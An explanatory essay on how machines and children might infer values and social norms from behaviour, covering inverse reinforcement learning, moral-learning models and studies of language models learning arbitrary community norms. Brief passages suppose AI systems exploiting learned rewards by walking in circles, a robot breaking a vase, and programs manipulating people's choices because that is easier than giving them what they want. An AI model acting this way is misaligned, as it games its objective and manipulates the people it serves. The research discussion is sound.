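For the woman who finds a wallet, a researcher describes each option by a few features, such as whether the owner gets his wallet back, how much cash she gains and how far she has to walk. Her reward for an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much she cares about it. Suppose the weights are 3 for the owner getting his wallet back, 1 for every $50 she gains, and −1 for every ten minutes of walking. If the wallet holds $50 and the owner lives ten minutes away, returning it is worth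 3 − 1 = 2 to her and keeping it is worth 1.

Real people don't choose the better option every time, so most researchers assume a noisy chooser, who picks better options more often. In the usual formula, the probability that she returns the wallet is

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73,

where the exponents are the values of the two options. If returning it were worth 3 more than keeping it, she would return it about 95% of the time. Economists usually attribute the noise to things the observer can't see, such as a sore foot, while computer scientists often treat it as error.

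To find the weights, the program starts with a guess, calculates how someone with those weights would behave, and compares this with what the person did. If she returned more wallets than predicted, it raises the weight on the owner getting his wallet back. It repeats this until the predicted and observed totals match for every feature. When one choice leads to others, as on a journey, the value of an option also includes the rewards that are likely to follow.

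This works well for some purposes. Rawat and Rust report that one such program predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips it had not learned from. Researchers at Google applied the method to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. Both teams knew roughly what drivers care about, and drivers seldom choose a route because they fear how other people will react.

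### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell noticed that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If nothing matters to the woman, no option is better than any other, so whatever she does is the best she can do.

The noisy-chooser model rules out the possibility that nothing matters to the person being observed, because such a person would choose at random. But many other answers remain. If the woman returns 73% of wallets, the observer can infer that returning one is worth 1 more to her than keeping it, but the values could be 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. In ten situations with two options each, the observer can learn ten probabilities from her behaviour but has twenty rewards to find.

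Adding 100 to both options does no harm, since she would make the same choices. The trouble starts when one action leads to another. Suppose that she walks from the tram stop to a corner and from there to the owner's door, where her walk ends. There is also a side street at the corner, a dead end that brings her back to where she was. Here are two sets of rewards for her steps:

| Step | She cares only about the door | She also likes the corner |
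|---|---|---|
| From the tram stop to the corner | 0 | 4 |
| From the corner to the door | 10 | 6 |
| From the corner back to the tram stop | 0 | −4 |
| Into the side street and back to the corner | 0 | 0 |

The walk to the door is worth 10 in both columns, and her best choice from any point is to keep heading for the door, so no number of walks would show which column is right. Suppose the city then extends the side street to the tram stop. A machine with the rewards on the left still goes to the door, but one with those on the right can earn 4 by walking to the corner, return through the side street for a reward of 0, and repeat. After three rounds it has earned 12, more than the 10 it would get by going to the door, so it keeps walking in circles, like the cartoon dog that gets praise for every step forward.

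Mathematicians call such adjustments *potential shaping* and have worked out how much uncertainty they leave. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observers can recover a noisy chooser's rewards, except for a constant added to all of them, if they see her act in two environments where her actions have sufficiently different consequences. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the uncertainty remains in a single environment however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to environments with infinitely many situations and actions, and also allows for rewards in situations that never arise, which behaviour cannot reveal.

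Researchers can still choose one reward function from the many that fit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does so by imposing a convention, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards with a simple structure, such as ones that are zero almost everywhere. For the walk from the tram stop, that would mean choosing the left-hand column. However, Rawat and Rust warn that a reward function chosen by the wrong convention can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions when circumstances change.

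The convention can work well when it suits the case. In a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues, programs learned from demonstrations how a simulated four-legged "ant" should walk. The researchers then disabled two of its legs. A program whose learned reward was tied to the original body failed completely. Another program had separated the goal from the effects of potential shaping. Its learned reward still worked, and the ant developed a new way of crawling. However, the proof that this separation works requires that actions have fully predictable results and that rewards depend only on where the agent is, not on what it does. Morality rarely meets the second condition, since people care whether a man earned his money or stole it.

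Norms add another difficulty because people also react to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that observers who see only one fixed pair of strategies may be unable to recover a player's exact rewards. The paper therefore aims only to find rewards that lead to roughly the same best responses. Those rewards may be enough to predict how someone will respond to her neighbours, but they don't show exactly what she values.

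### Telling wants from mistakes

All these results assume that people are good at getting what they want, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes. If the wallet lies in the woman's drawer for a year, she may have wanted the cash, or she may have meant to return it and kept putting it off.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the process that turns wants into actions, including any biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward function.

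When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. One explanation is that the woman wants the owner to have his wallet and chooses sensible means to her ends. The reverse explanation is that she wants him to lose it and always chooses the worst means to her ends, which would also lead her to walk to his door and hand him the wallet. She would act the same way in every possible situation under either explanation, so observing her in other circumstances could not show which is right. Simplicity could not settle it either, because the program for the second explanation is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

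Other silly explanations are also very simple. The woman may want nothing and return wallets by reflex, or she may want only to do, at each moment, exactly what she is doing. Both need little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation would also have to describe her biases in detail. For example, in one experiment people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation is therefore more complex than the silly ones, but they don't prove it. Their result about reversed wants is firmer, since it requires only a programming language in which a minus sign is short.

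Observers could infer a person's values better if they knew how she makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is weak. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is strong. If she decided by calculating the odds, she was after the money. But to learn this from her brain, a scientist would first have to know which brain activity is about the cards and which is about Bob.

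The usual reply is that nobody is like the perverse woman. People routinely infer one another's motives and often agree about them. They know from experience that human beings mostly try to get what they want and fail in familiar ways, and a machine could start from the same assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept most of this. They conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and they want to find the smallest set that a machine needs. Evolution doesn't easily rule out the perverse woman, because natural selection acts on what creatures do, and she does everything the sensible one does. Still, it seems reasonable to rule her out by assumption. Cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake are harder. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known gambling puzzle,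 and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine that followed one set of these judgments could attribute to a person values that neither she nor her neighbours would recognise.

A machine can also influence the behaviour it learns from. If a program shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product, it may infer that she likes the product. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this can get worse if a program is designed to satisfy people's wants, because changing what people do might be easier than giving them what they originally wanted.

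### Three explanations for a returned wallet

Now suppose an observer assumes ordinary psychology and wants to know why the woman returns the wallet. The possible motives are conviction (she follows the norm for its own sake), fear of getting caught, and sympathy for the owner. The observer starts by giving each a probability of 1/3.

If someone is watching, all three predict that she will return the wallet, so seeing her do so leaves the probabilities at 1/3 each. Seeing her return a hundred wallets in front of a neighbour would not change them either.

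One day she finds a wallet when nobody seems to be around. Suppose that she would return it with probability 0.9 out of conviction, 0.3 out of fear (she may worry about hidden cameras) and 0.6 out of sympathy. She returns it. The observer multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For conviction this gives

(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50.

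Then she finds an envelope of cash that belongs to a large company, which will never miss it. Again nobody is around. The probability that she returns it is the same as before if she is motivated by conviction or fear, but it falls to 0.2 if she is motivated by sympathy, because there is no one to feel sorry for. She returns this envelope too.

| What the observer has seen her return | Conviction | Fear | Sympathy |
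|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of wallets while someone watched | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Also a wallet when nobody watched | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Also the company's envelope when nobody watched | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The observer has learned more from two returns in new circumstances than from a hundred in the old one. More unwatched wallets would also have helped, but only because the example assumes that sympathy leads people to return them less reliably than conviction does. If a very sympathetic woman also returned nine unwatched wallets out of ten, the observer couldn't tell her from a woman of conviction using any number of unwatched wallets, but could using the envelope.

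The psychological assumptions are in the figures 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, which the observer needs before watching the woman. The observer must also have thought of the right explanations. If she believes that God sees everything, she may return every wallet out of fear, and the observer will mistake her fear for conviction. Many people also act from several motives at once.

It is also hard to observe people who think nobody is watching. Kochanska and colleagues did this with toddlers by leaving them alone with the forbidden toys. But if a machine observes adults through a camera at a tram stop, those who know about it may behave differently.

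### What the lost wallets revealed

In a large study of lost wallets, Cohn and colleagues varied how much money the wallets held. Each wallet held business cards, a shopping list and usually a key, in a clear plastic case that let the person at the counter see at once what was inside. On average, about 40% of recipients emailed the owner when there was no money in the wallet, and about 51% did when there was roughly $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried about $94, and the figures there were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger.

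These results count against fear of getting caught as the main motive, but they don't separate conviction from sympathy. More money means a bigger loss for the owner, and survey respondents said it also makes keeping the wallet feel more like theft. The key is better evidence of sympathy because it mattered only to the owner. Recipients were about 9 percentage points more likely to email the owner when the wallet held a key as well as the same amount of money, so at least some of them cared about the owner. Most of those who emailed would presumably have done so without the key, and their reasons remain unclear.

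The evidence on fear is weaker. The researchers compared places with and without cameras, but they didn't choose at random which places had them. A stranger had also just handed over the wallet and could have come back to ask about it, so no recipient was quite in the position of the woman alone at the tram stop. Many recipients worked at reception desks, where looking after lost property may be part of the job. Because each person received only one wallet, the study shows what influences people on average but not why any one of them wrote.

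Critics objected most to counting emails. In China, where few recipients had emailed, Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported in 2023 that the email rate was again low. But they also checked whether the wallets could be recovered, and found that far more could be than the email rate suggested, because many people who never emailed the owner had kept the wallet safe. In the original data, they also found lower email rates in countries with more collectivist cultures. So anyone who ranked countries by emails would have mistaken a different idea of what to do with a lost wallet for dishonesty. A machine could easily make the same mistake, because someone has to tell it which actions count as returning a wallet.

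### How a child might work out whom others care about

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a computer model of how children could infer values from behaviour. The model covers one part of morality, which is how much people care about the welfare of others compared with their own. In the model, a person gives some weight to herself, her relatives, her own group and people in general. She may give extra weight to people she exchanges favours with, and to anyone in a wider circle of cooperators.

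Suppose that a villager gives a weight of 0.4 to herself, 0.3 to relatives, 0.2 to her group and 0.1 to everyone, and ignores favours. Weights that apply to the same person add up, so a sister in the village gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the villager can give up 5 units of welfare so that someone else gains 12, giving is worth

−0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (her weight on the other person) × 12.

The 0.6 in the formula is the weight left over after the weight she puts on herself. Doing nothing is worth 0, and she chooses in the same noisy way as the woman with the wallet.

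| Who would gain | Her weight on that person | Value of giving | Chance that she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister | 0.6 | 2.32 | 91% |
| Another villager | 0.3 | 0.16 | 54% |
| A stranger from elsewhere | 0.1 | −1.28 | 22% |

A child who watches such choices can work backwards to the weights. She doesn't need to see the same choice twice, because each one, whatever the amounts and whoever the people, is evidence about the same few numbers. If she learns that her mother gives relatives a high weight, she can also predict how her mother will treat a cousin who hasn't been born yet. The simulated child assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so what she learns about one neighbour helps her to understand the next. (Nichols and colleagues' learner, who works out which acts a rule forbids, relies on the same kind of statistical reasoning.)

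Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw between 500 and 2,000 choices, mostly by its relatives and its own group. Its estimates of their weights were soon good, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. This shows that such learning is possible in principle. But the study contains no data from children, who don't see hundreds of choices with the gains and losses marked on each.

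The model also depends on strong assumptions. The learner knows from the start which kinds of relationship may matter, who is related to whom and who belongs to which group. She can measure everyone's welfare on a single scale. She also assumes that people choose sensibly, with some random error, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers must start with.

In the wallet example, the model's biggest omission is fear. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that people don't plan for the later repercussions of their actions, and they account for any concern about reputation only through the two principles about favours and cooperation. So if a woman returns strangers' wallets only because the neighbours are watching, a learner who uses this model will conclude that she cares about strangers, or about a circle of cooperators that includes them. Kleiman-Weiner and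 colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity when a man is kind to a few members of another group. He may be impartial, or he may be prejudiced and have a few friends in that group.

Finally, a child can know what her mother cares about without caring about it herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a separate rule for this, in which learners move their own weights towards those of the people they value, starting with their caregivers. Similarly, Kochanska's fearless children seem to adopt their mothers' rules because of a warm relationship. Even a machine that inferred people's values perfectly would also need some reason to act on them.

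### From what people do to what they ought to do

Even perfect knowledge of what people value would not show what anyone ought to do. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. A machine that learned from a town of slaveholders might describe their values accurately, but that accuracy would be no evidence that the values were right.

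Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison helps up to a point, since both inferences need an extra assumption. But whether the woman cares about the wallet's owner is a fact about her, even if it is hidden. Better psychology might uncover that fact, but it can't establish that she is right to care.

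Some engineers would answer that a machine needs no moral opinions. Its designers decide that it should help people get what they want, and it only has to learn what that is. This is consistent with Hume, because the "ought" comes from the designers' decision. However, the designers must then defend that decision. The owner of the wallet and the thief both want the cash, so learning what people want isn't enough to determine whom the machine should help.

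The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1964 that some facts do imply obligations. If Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, then Jones ought to pay, because to promise is to put oneself under an obligation. Property might work similarly, so a machine that understood ownership would also understand that a found wallet should be returned. But the machine would learn from this only what the institution of property requires, and under slavery that institution required people to return runaway slaves.

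A more promising reply is that people do more than follow customs. They also apologise, complain, argue and campaign to change the law, and a machine could use all this as evidence of what they would endorse on reflection. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model a simple form of such reflection, in which learners adjust the weight they give to others' interests to fit their feelings about particular people. May describes a change of this kind among Americans with a gay child or friend, who stopped condemning gay people.

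In their simulations, this process could change a whole society's values. People began by caring mainly about relatives and their own group. When a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, impartial values were dominant after three generations. This took about ten generations when people became attached mostly to those they already met often. The same process could also make people less impartial. A learner with impartial values who came to hate one person could restore consistency by caring less about whole categories of people. Reflection that aims only at consistency can therefore make someone's values worse, though calling them worse is itself a moral judgment.

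Like a machine that learns by observing people, children learn from flawed adults, and many become decent people. This suggests that flawed examples don't prevent learning in practice. But children also argue with what they learn, and some reject it, which takes more than accurate inference.

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn shows how much conduct, belief and morality can differ. Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and becomes fond of him. Everyone Huck knows has taught him that helping a slave to escape is stealing. He believes it, expects to go to hell, and helps Jim anyway. An observer who learned from Huck's moral opinions, or from what his neighbours do, would send Jim back. Learning from Huck's actions instead would lead the observer to help Jim, but nothing in these people's behaviour shows that Huck is the one to learn from.

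## What have machines learned by observing people and communities?

House and colleagues found that children's sharing starts to differ between societies in middle childhood. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine could similarly learn a group's generosity by observing its members.

### Onions on the counter

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who described themselves as White and 110 who described themselves as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to be more generous, because earlier research had suggested that Latinos in the US tend to put more weight on the welfare of their group.

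Participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooking video game, in 60-second rounds. Each soup took three onions and earned its cook 10 points. A second chef worked on the other side of the kitchen, much further from the onions, and called for help whenever it walked empty-handed past the counter between the two chefs. Participants could leave an onion on the counter for the other chef, but this took time away from making their own soup. They did not know that the other chef was a computer program.

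In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. Individuals within each group varied more than the group averages did, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. In the second round, participants worked on the harder side of the kitchen, and the other chef helped half of them. Those who received help gave away far more onions in the third round than in the first, while the rest gave about as many as before. If one minute with a helpful stranger can change people's generosity this much, the first-round figures probably don't measure fixed values.

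The researchers then applied inverse reinforcement learning to 2,958 short recordings from the first round, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when she put it down. In 476 of them, the player left the onion for the other chef. The researchers described each moment with 18 numbers, which covered where the player's chef was, which way it was facing, whether an onion was on the counter or in the pot, and whether either chef was holding one.

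A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward, and the program adjusted the network to fit what people had done. The researchers trained one agent (a program that chooses actions) on each group's recordings. For comparison, they trained a third agent only on recordings of players who gave the onion away and a fourth only on recordings of players who kept it.

The researchers measured an agent's generosity by dividing the average reward it would get while giving an onion away by the average reward it would get while cooking with it. This ratio was highest for the agent trained only on giving, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained only on keeping. So the Latino-trained and White-trained agents ranked in the same order as the groups they were trained on. But because the ratio compares rewards, it doesn't show that these agents would have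 given away 0.24 and 0.14 onions per soup. The Latino-trained agent also had the higher ratio in six new kitchens, without any further training.

### From onions to money

A machine that only copied movements around a kitchen could not use them elsewhere, so Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards would carry over to a game about money.

The agent starts with 5 units of money and another player with 2. At each of 100 steps, both must spend 1 or 2 units. Every 6 to 10 steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, but the other player gets only 2 and soon runs out. The agent can give away one unit per step. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in which it has money, plus a smaller reward if the other player has some too, and it loses 1 when its own balance falls to zero. The size of the smaller reward comes from the cooking game.

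| Data the agent learned from | Reward for the other player having money | Total reward when both have money |
|---|---|---|
| Only players keeping onions | 0 | 1.00 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| Only players giving onions away | 1 | 2.00 |

The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other player had run out.

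This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers did the hardest part themselves. They decided that "onions in the pot" in the first game corresponded to "I have money" in the second, and that "the other chef has an onion" corresponded to "the other player has money". A child who learns to share toys, by contrast, has to work out for herself that sharing sweets is similar. Once the researchers had matched the two games, it was hardly surprising that the agent with the larger weight on the other player's money gave more away.

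Nobody tested whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way in the money game. They might not, because people's generosity depends on how they interpret the situation. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

### What the agents could not have learned

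The program could attribute people's behaviour only to what the 18 numbers described. None recorded that the other chef had the worse side of the kitchen, or whether it had called for help. If participants gave onions because someone had asked, or because they thought the layout was unfair, the program would still have inferred that they liked the other chef to have an onion. The researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons either. As with the returned wallet, the same act could come from sympathy, a sense of fairness or a wish to look nice.

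Participants also received $2 however many soups they delivered, so giving away an onion reduced their points but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might have been larger or smaller if the points had been worth money.

Averaging hides other differences. Men gave away more onions than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the one between the ethnic groups. Nearly half of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants. The groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for gender, but the agents learned from the unadjusted recordings, so the "White" agent may have partly learned how women played. A Latino woman who never shares onions would also get little benefit from a machine that treats her as a typical member of her group.

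The experiment shows that inverse reinforcement learning can detect a modest difference between groups of real people in a messy game and express it as numbers that a person can inspect. This falls far short of learning a culture's values, as the researchers say.

### Different values, same route

Other researchers have tried to get programs to learn several values at once. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the task into two steps. First, the program learns what each value means in a particular setting from comparisons, such as how much more comfortable one route is than another. Then it infers from someone's choices how much weight that person gives to each value.

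They tested this on simulated drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The drivers cared about saving fuel, comfort and saving time, in different proportions, and always took the best route by their own standards. The program learned to choose the same routes as every driver, apart from ties, but it did not always recover the driver's weights:

| True weights (fuel, comfort, time) | Inferred weights | Agreement on random pairs of routes |
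|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about fuel at all, but the program concluded that she does. In this network, the faster roads also use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver worried about the climate often make the same choices. If cars changed so that driving fast used more fuel, their choices would differ, and the wrong weights would lead to wrong predictions. In a second test, with simulated firefighters whose two values conflicted more, the program recovered the weights almost exactly.

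The conditions were favourable because the simulated drivers made no mistakes and chose routes based only on the three values on the list. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results would extend to real data.

The same team also addressed the problem of averaging in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026). Their program compares people's preferences and groups those with similar priorities, rather than sorting people by ethnicity or any other label. People must tell it which of two courses of action they prefer overall, and which better serves each value. One reason for asking is that a program shown only people's best choices may learn to recognise those without being able to rank the rest.

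The program has to choose how many groups to form. Suppose ten people each compare 20 pairs of actions. If one set of weights for everybody gets 4 of each person's answers wrong, its score for representing them is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Using separate weights for two groups might reduce the errors to one per person, which raises the score to 0.95. Ten groups of one person could reach 1, but some would be nearly identical. The researchers therefore also measure how often the two most similar groups disagree, and look for a division that does well on both measures.

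This is better than assuming that all Latinos or all White people have the same values. But it assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. Shweder's participants in Bhubaneswar and Chicago may have cared equally about harm but disagreed about whether a son harmed his dead father by eating chicken. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail in multicultural societies, where a method for learning different values would be most useful.

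### Norms instead of values

All these programs try to find out what people want. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks this is the wrong target. In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), she criticises the usual picture of engineers extracting values from people's heads or a written document and putting them into a machine. She argues that groups of people live together by coordinating on shared judgments about what is acceptable, and that these judgments shape people's values. The judgments can also change quickly. Norms about wearing masks changed within weeks during the Covid pandemic, so a machine that had learned them one month could have been wrong the next.

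Hadfield wants machines to have *normative competence*, the ability to learn through interaction which norms a particular community enforces, and to follow them. She says people have this ability, since a newcomer to any community in the world could eventually work out how to behave there. To do the same, a machine would have to keep watching what people punish and whom they treat as an authority on what is allowed.

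Hadfield gives the example of a worker who earns a dollar for every box he carries across a room. When a vase is in his path, he walks around it, even though his contract doesn't mention vases, because he can imagine losing his job or his reputation if he breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Many people would also avoid the vase because they don't want to break other people's things, but a machine with normative competence in Hadfield's sense could behave well without caring about anybody.

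Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues have a similar view. They think people mostly decide how to act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this, and communities maintain this conduct by sanctioning people who depart from it. They also doubt that people would agree on values if they reasoned for long enough. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, and want machines to adapt to the norms of each patch and help people with different norms get along.

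One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to write down the one correct set of values. A machine with values fixed in 1800 would have approved of much that people now condemn. Sanctions are also easier to observe than motives, since a shopkeeper who refuses to serve a customer does so in public. But they can still be hard to interpret. Most passengers in the Athens underground said nothing about litter, so a machine that looked only for sanctions might have concluded that littering was allowed.

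### Why a pointless rule may be useful

Many norms have no obvious purpose. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Hadfield used the term *silly rules* for those that don't directly affect anyone's welfare, such as which hand to eat with. They argued that such rules help people judge whether a group enforces its norms. Someone who sees a neighbour scold a man for using the wrong hand learns, at little risk to anyone, that people here take rules seriously, and can be more confident that they would also act against a thief.

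Raphael Köster and colleagues, including Hadfield and Leibo, tested a related idea in 2022 with simulated agents that learned to gather berries by trial and error. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came later, so agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. In some simulations, eating that berry was taboo. An agent that ate it acquired a visible mark, and other agents earned a reward for punishing the marked agent. The agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it, because punishment came sooner than the illness.

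Surprisingly, agents did better overall when the researchers added a second taboo, against a harmless berry, even though this left them with less food they could safely eat. With more offenders, agents got more practice in punishing, which made the useful taboo more effective. Agents learned to punish before they learned to comply, as one would expect if they complied only to avoid punishment.

These simulations are evidence about how enforcement can develop, but not about how a newcomer discovers a norm. The researchers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded those who punished them. Real communities don't mark people who break their rules, and people who punish strangers are often worse off for it.

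### A newcomer who gets no reply

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a study that Hadfield co-wrote, placed a language model with two others that followed a norm it didn't know. The two discussed difficult multiple-choice questions, and the newcomer could get more answers right if it saw their reasoning. They shared that reasoning only if the newcomer's message complied with the norm. Otherwise it got an unhelpful reply such as "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first, then took part more and more over a series of 50 questions.

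The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms. One required a light-bulb emoji in every message, another required messages to start with the invented word "gramblix", and another replaced "and" with "drendal". They chose arbitrary norms because a language model has already read about most ordinary ones. If a model is polite in a community that demands politeness, it may be repeating what it learned in training. No text would have taught it to say "drendal", so a model that starts saying it must have learned it from the community. Some norms were less unfamiliar, such as one requiring at least three paragraphs, which a model might well write anyway.

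In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. The researchers report that this version failed even with Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model than the one they mainly used.

They then added a *normative module*, a separate component that reads earlier conversations and rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

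- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to fit the patterns in the conversations, without stating any rule.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then applies the description.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that the community accepted with those it rejected.
- *Theory of Mind* guesses what each member believes the norm to be, and revises its own guess to match.

All this helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average, although it is the only design that never tries to work out what the norm is. The choice of model inside the module mattered at least as much. Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three that the researchers compare in detail, followed norms 69% of the time, and the other two managed about 35%. With Infer + Edit the gap was enormous, at 63% for the largest model and 12% and 6% for the others. Norms that required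 adding a symbol or a phrase were much easier than those that required using a word an exact number of times, which the modules followed only 17% of the time. (The paper's figures for individual norms don't all agree with one another, so only the broad pattern is reliable.)

### Copying everything

In a further experiment, some members of the community also had personal habits, such as adding a star or using the word "side". Nobody enforced these habits, so copying them did not affect whether the newcomer got a reply. The modules copied them anyway, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case, the module correctly identified the norm, which was to include a lightning bolt, but also treated a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message.

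Experiments on over-imitation found that young children also copy useless actions. Copying too much is often sensible. A new employee who doesn't know whether the ties or the Friday cakes are compulsory can wear a tie and bring a cake. Direct Edit's instructions also required it to match the patterns it saw, which made copying habits almost unavoidable. The designs that took account of refusals copied somewhat fewer habits, but still copied many.

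Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying them left less room for the answer. Both the newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the norm fell sharply, by more than half with the largest model. A newcomer that had learned which behaviour earned it a reply would have skipped the sonnet. The researchers conclude that the modules instead kept copying the habits and ran out of room for the rest. They contrast this with a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, in which preschool children copied useless actions less when copying had a material cost.

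However, no child or adult tried the debating task, so the comparison is loose. Many people would also struggle to discover from silence alone that they must use the word "true" exactly twice. People who keep getting no answer usually ask what they are doing wrong. Hadfield suspects learning a community's norms may be too hard without an authority to consult, especially if many of the norms are silly.

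The newcomer in the main experiments was Gemma-3 4B, a small model. Its size matters mainly for the claim that memory alone is not enough, because a different and sometimes much larger model did the learning in the experiments with modules. The test with Claude Sonnet partly addresses this, but the newcomer's instructions never mentioned that the community might have a norm. They only told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage. The instructions for most of the modules mentioned norms or criteria, and two suggested looking for symbols or odd formatting, so some of the improvement may have come from being told what to look for.

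The experiment is good evidence that these models do not reliably separate enforced norms from habits when they learn from examples in this way. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because the larger model did so much better and all the tests used one set of questions and one kind of community. As one remedy, Wynn and colleagues suggest building systems that work out whether a message would have been refused without a particular feature. A newcomer could test this by leaving out the star once and seeing whether anyone still replied.

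### When the community is wrong

A machine that could do all this perfectly would learn bad norms as readily as good ones, because punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, as Boyd and Richerson showed. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that learns values from a prejudiced group may acquire its prejudices. They suggest filters to block discriminatory behaviour, but someone has to decide what to filter, and they can't work that out from the group's own conduct.

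An audience member at Hadfield's talk worried that institutions may drift away from what people want if machines carry out their decisions. Institutions can do very bad things, he said, but they have always needed people to carry out those decisions, and people can refuse or rebel. Hadfield replied that a machine can follow human institutions without taking part in them as a judge or a voter, and that juries of ordinary citizens could decide whether a machine's conduct was acceptable. She admitted that societies have failed to control powerful corporations, which are also artificial members of a kind.

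Hadfield's reply deals better with the worry about who makes the rules than with the worry about who enforces them. People changed their minds about slavery and gay people partly because some individuals broke the old norms and got away with it. If thousands of machines had noticed every breach and reliably refused to deal with the offender, the first dissenters would have had a much harder time. Hadfield can say that a community's norms include its ways of changing them, such as protest, courts and elections, and that a competent machine would respect those too. That answer works reasonably well in a democracy, but much less well in a place that punishes protest.

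A person can know a norm without obeying it. People who hid runaway slaves needed to know what their neighbours would punish so that they could avoid getting caught. A machine could likewise use its knowledge of norms to predict how people will react, without basing its decisions on those reactions alone. But it would then need some other basis for deciding which norms to follow.

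## Do explanation and reward teach language models values as they teach children?

Language models learn many norms before anyone deliberately teaches them any, because people constantly write about one another's conduct. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. Suppose a passage reads "He found a wallet and spent the cash, and when his sister heard about it she was". After enough training, the model will give "furious" a higher probability than "delighted", even though the passage doesn't state a rule about keeping found money.

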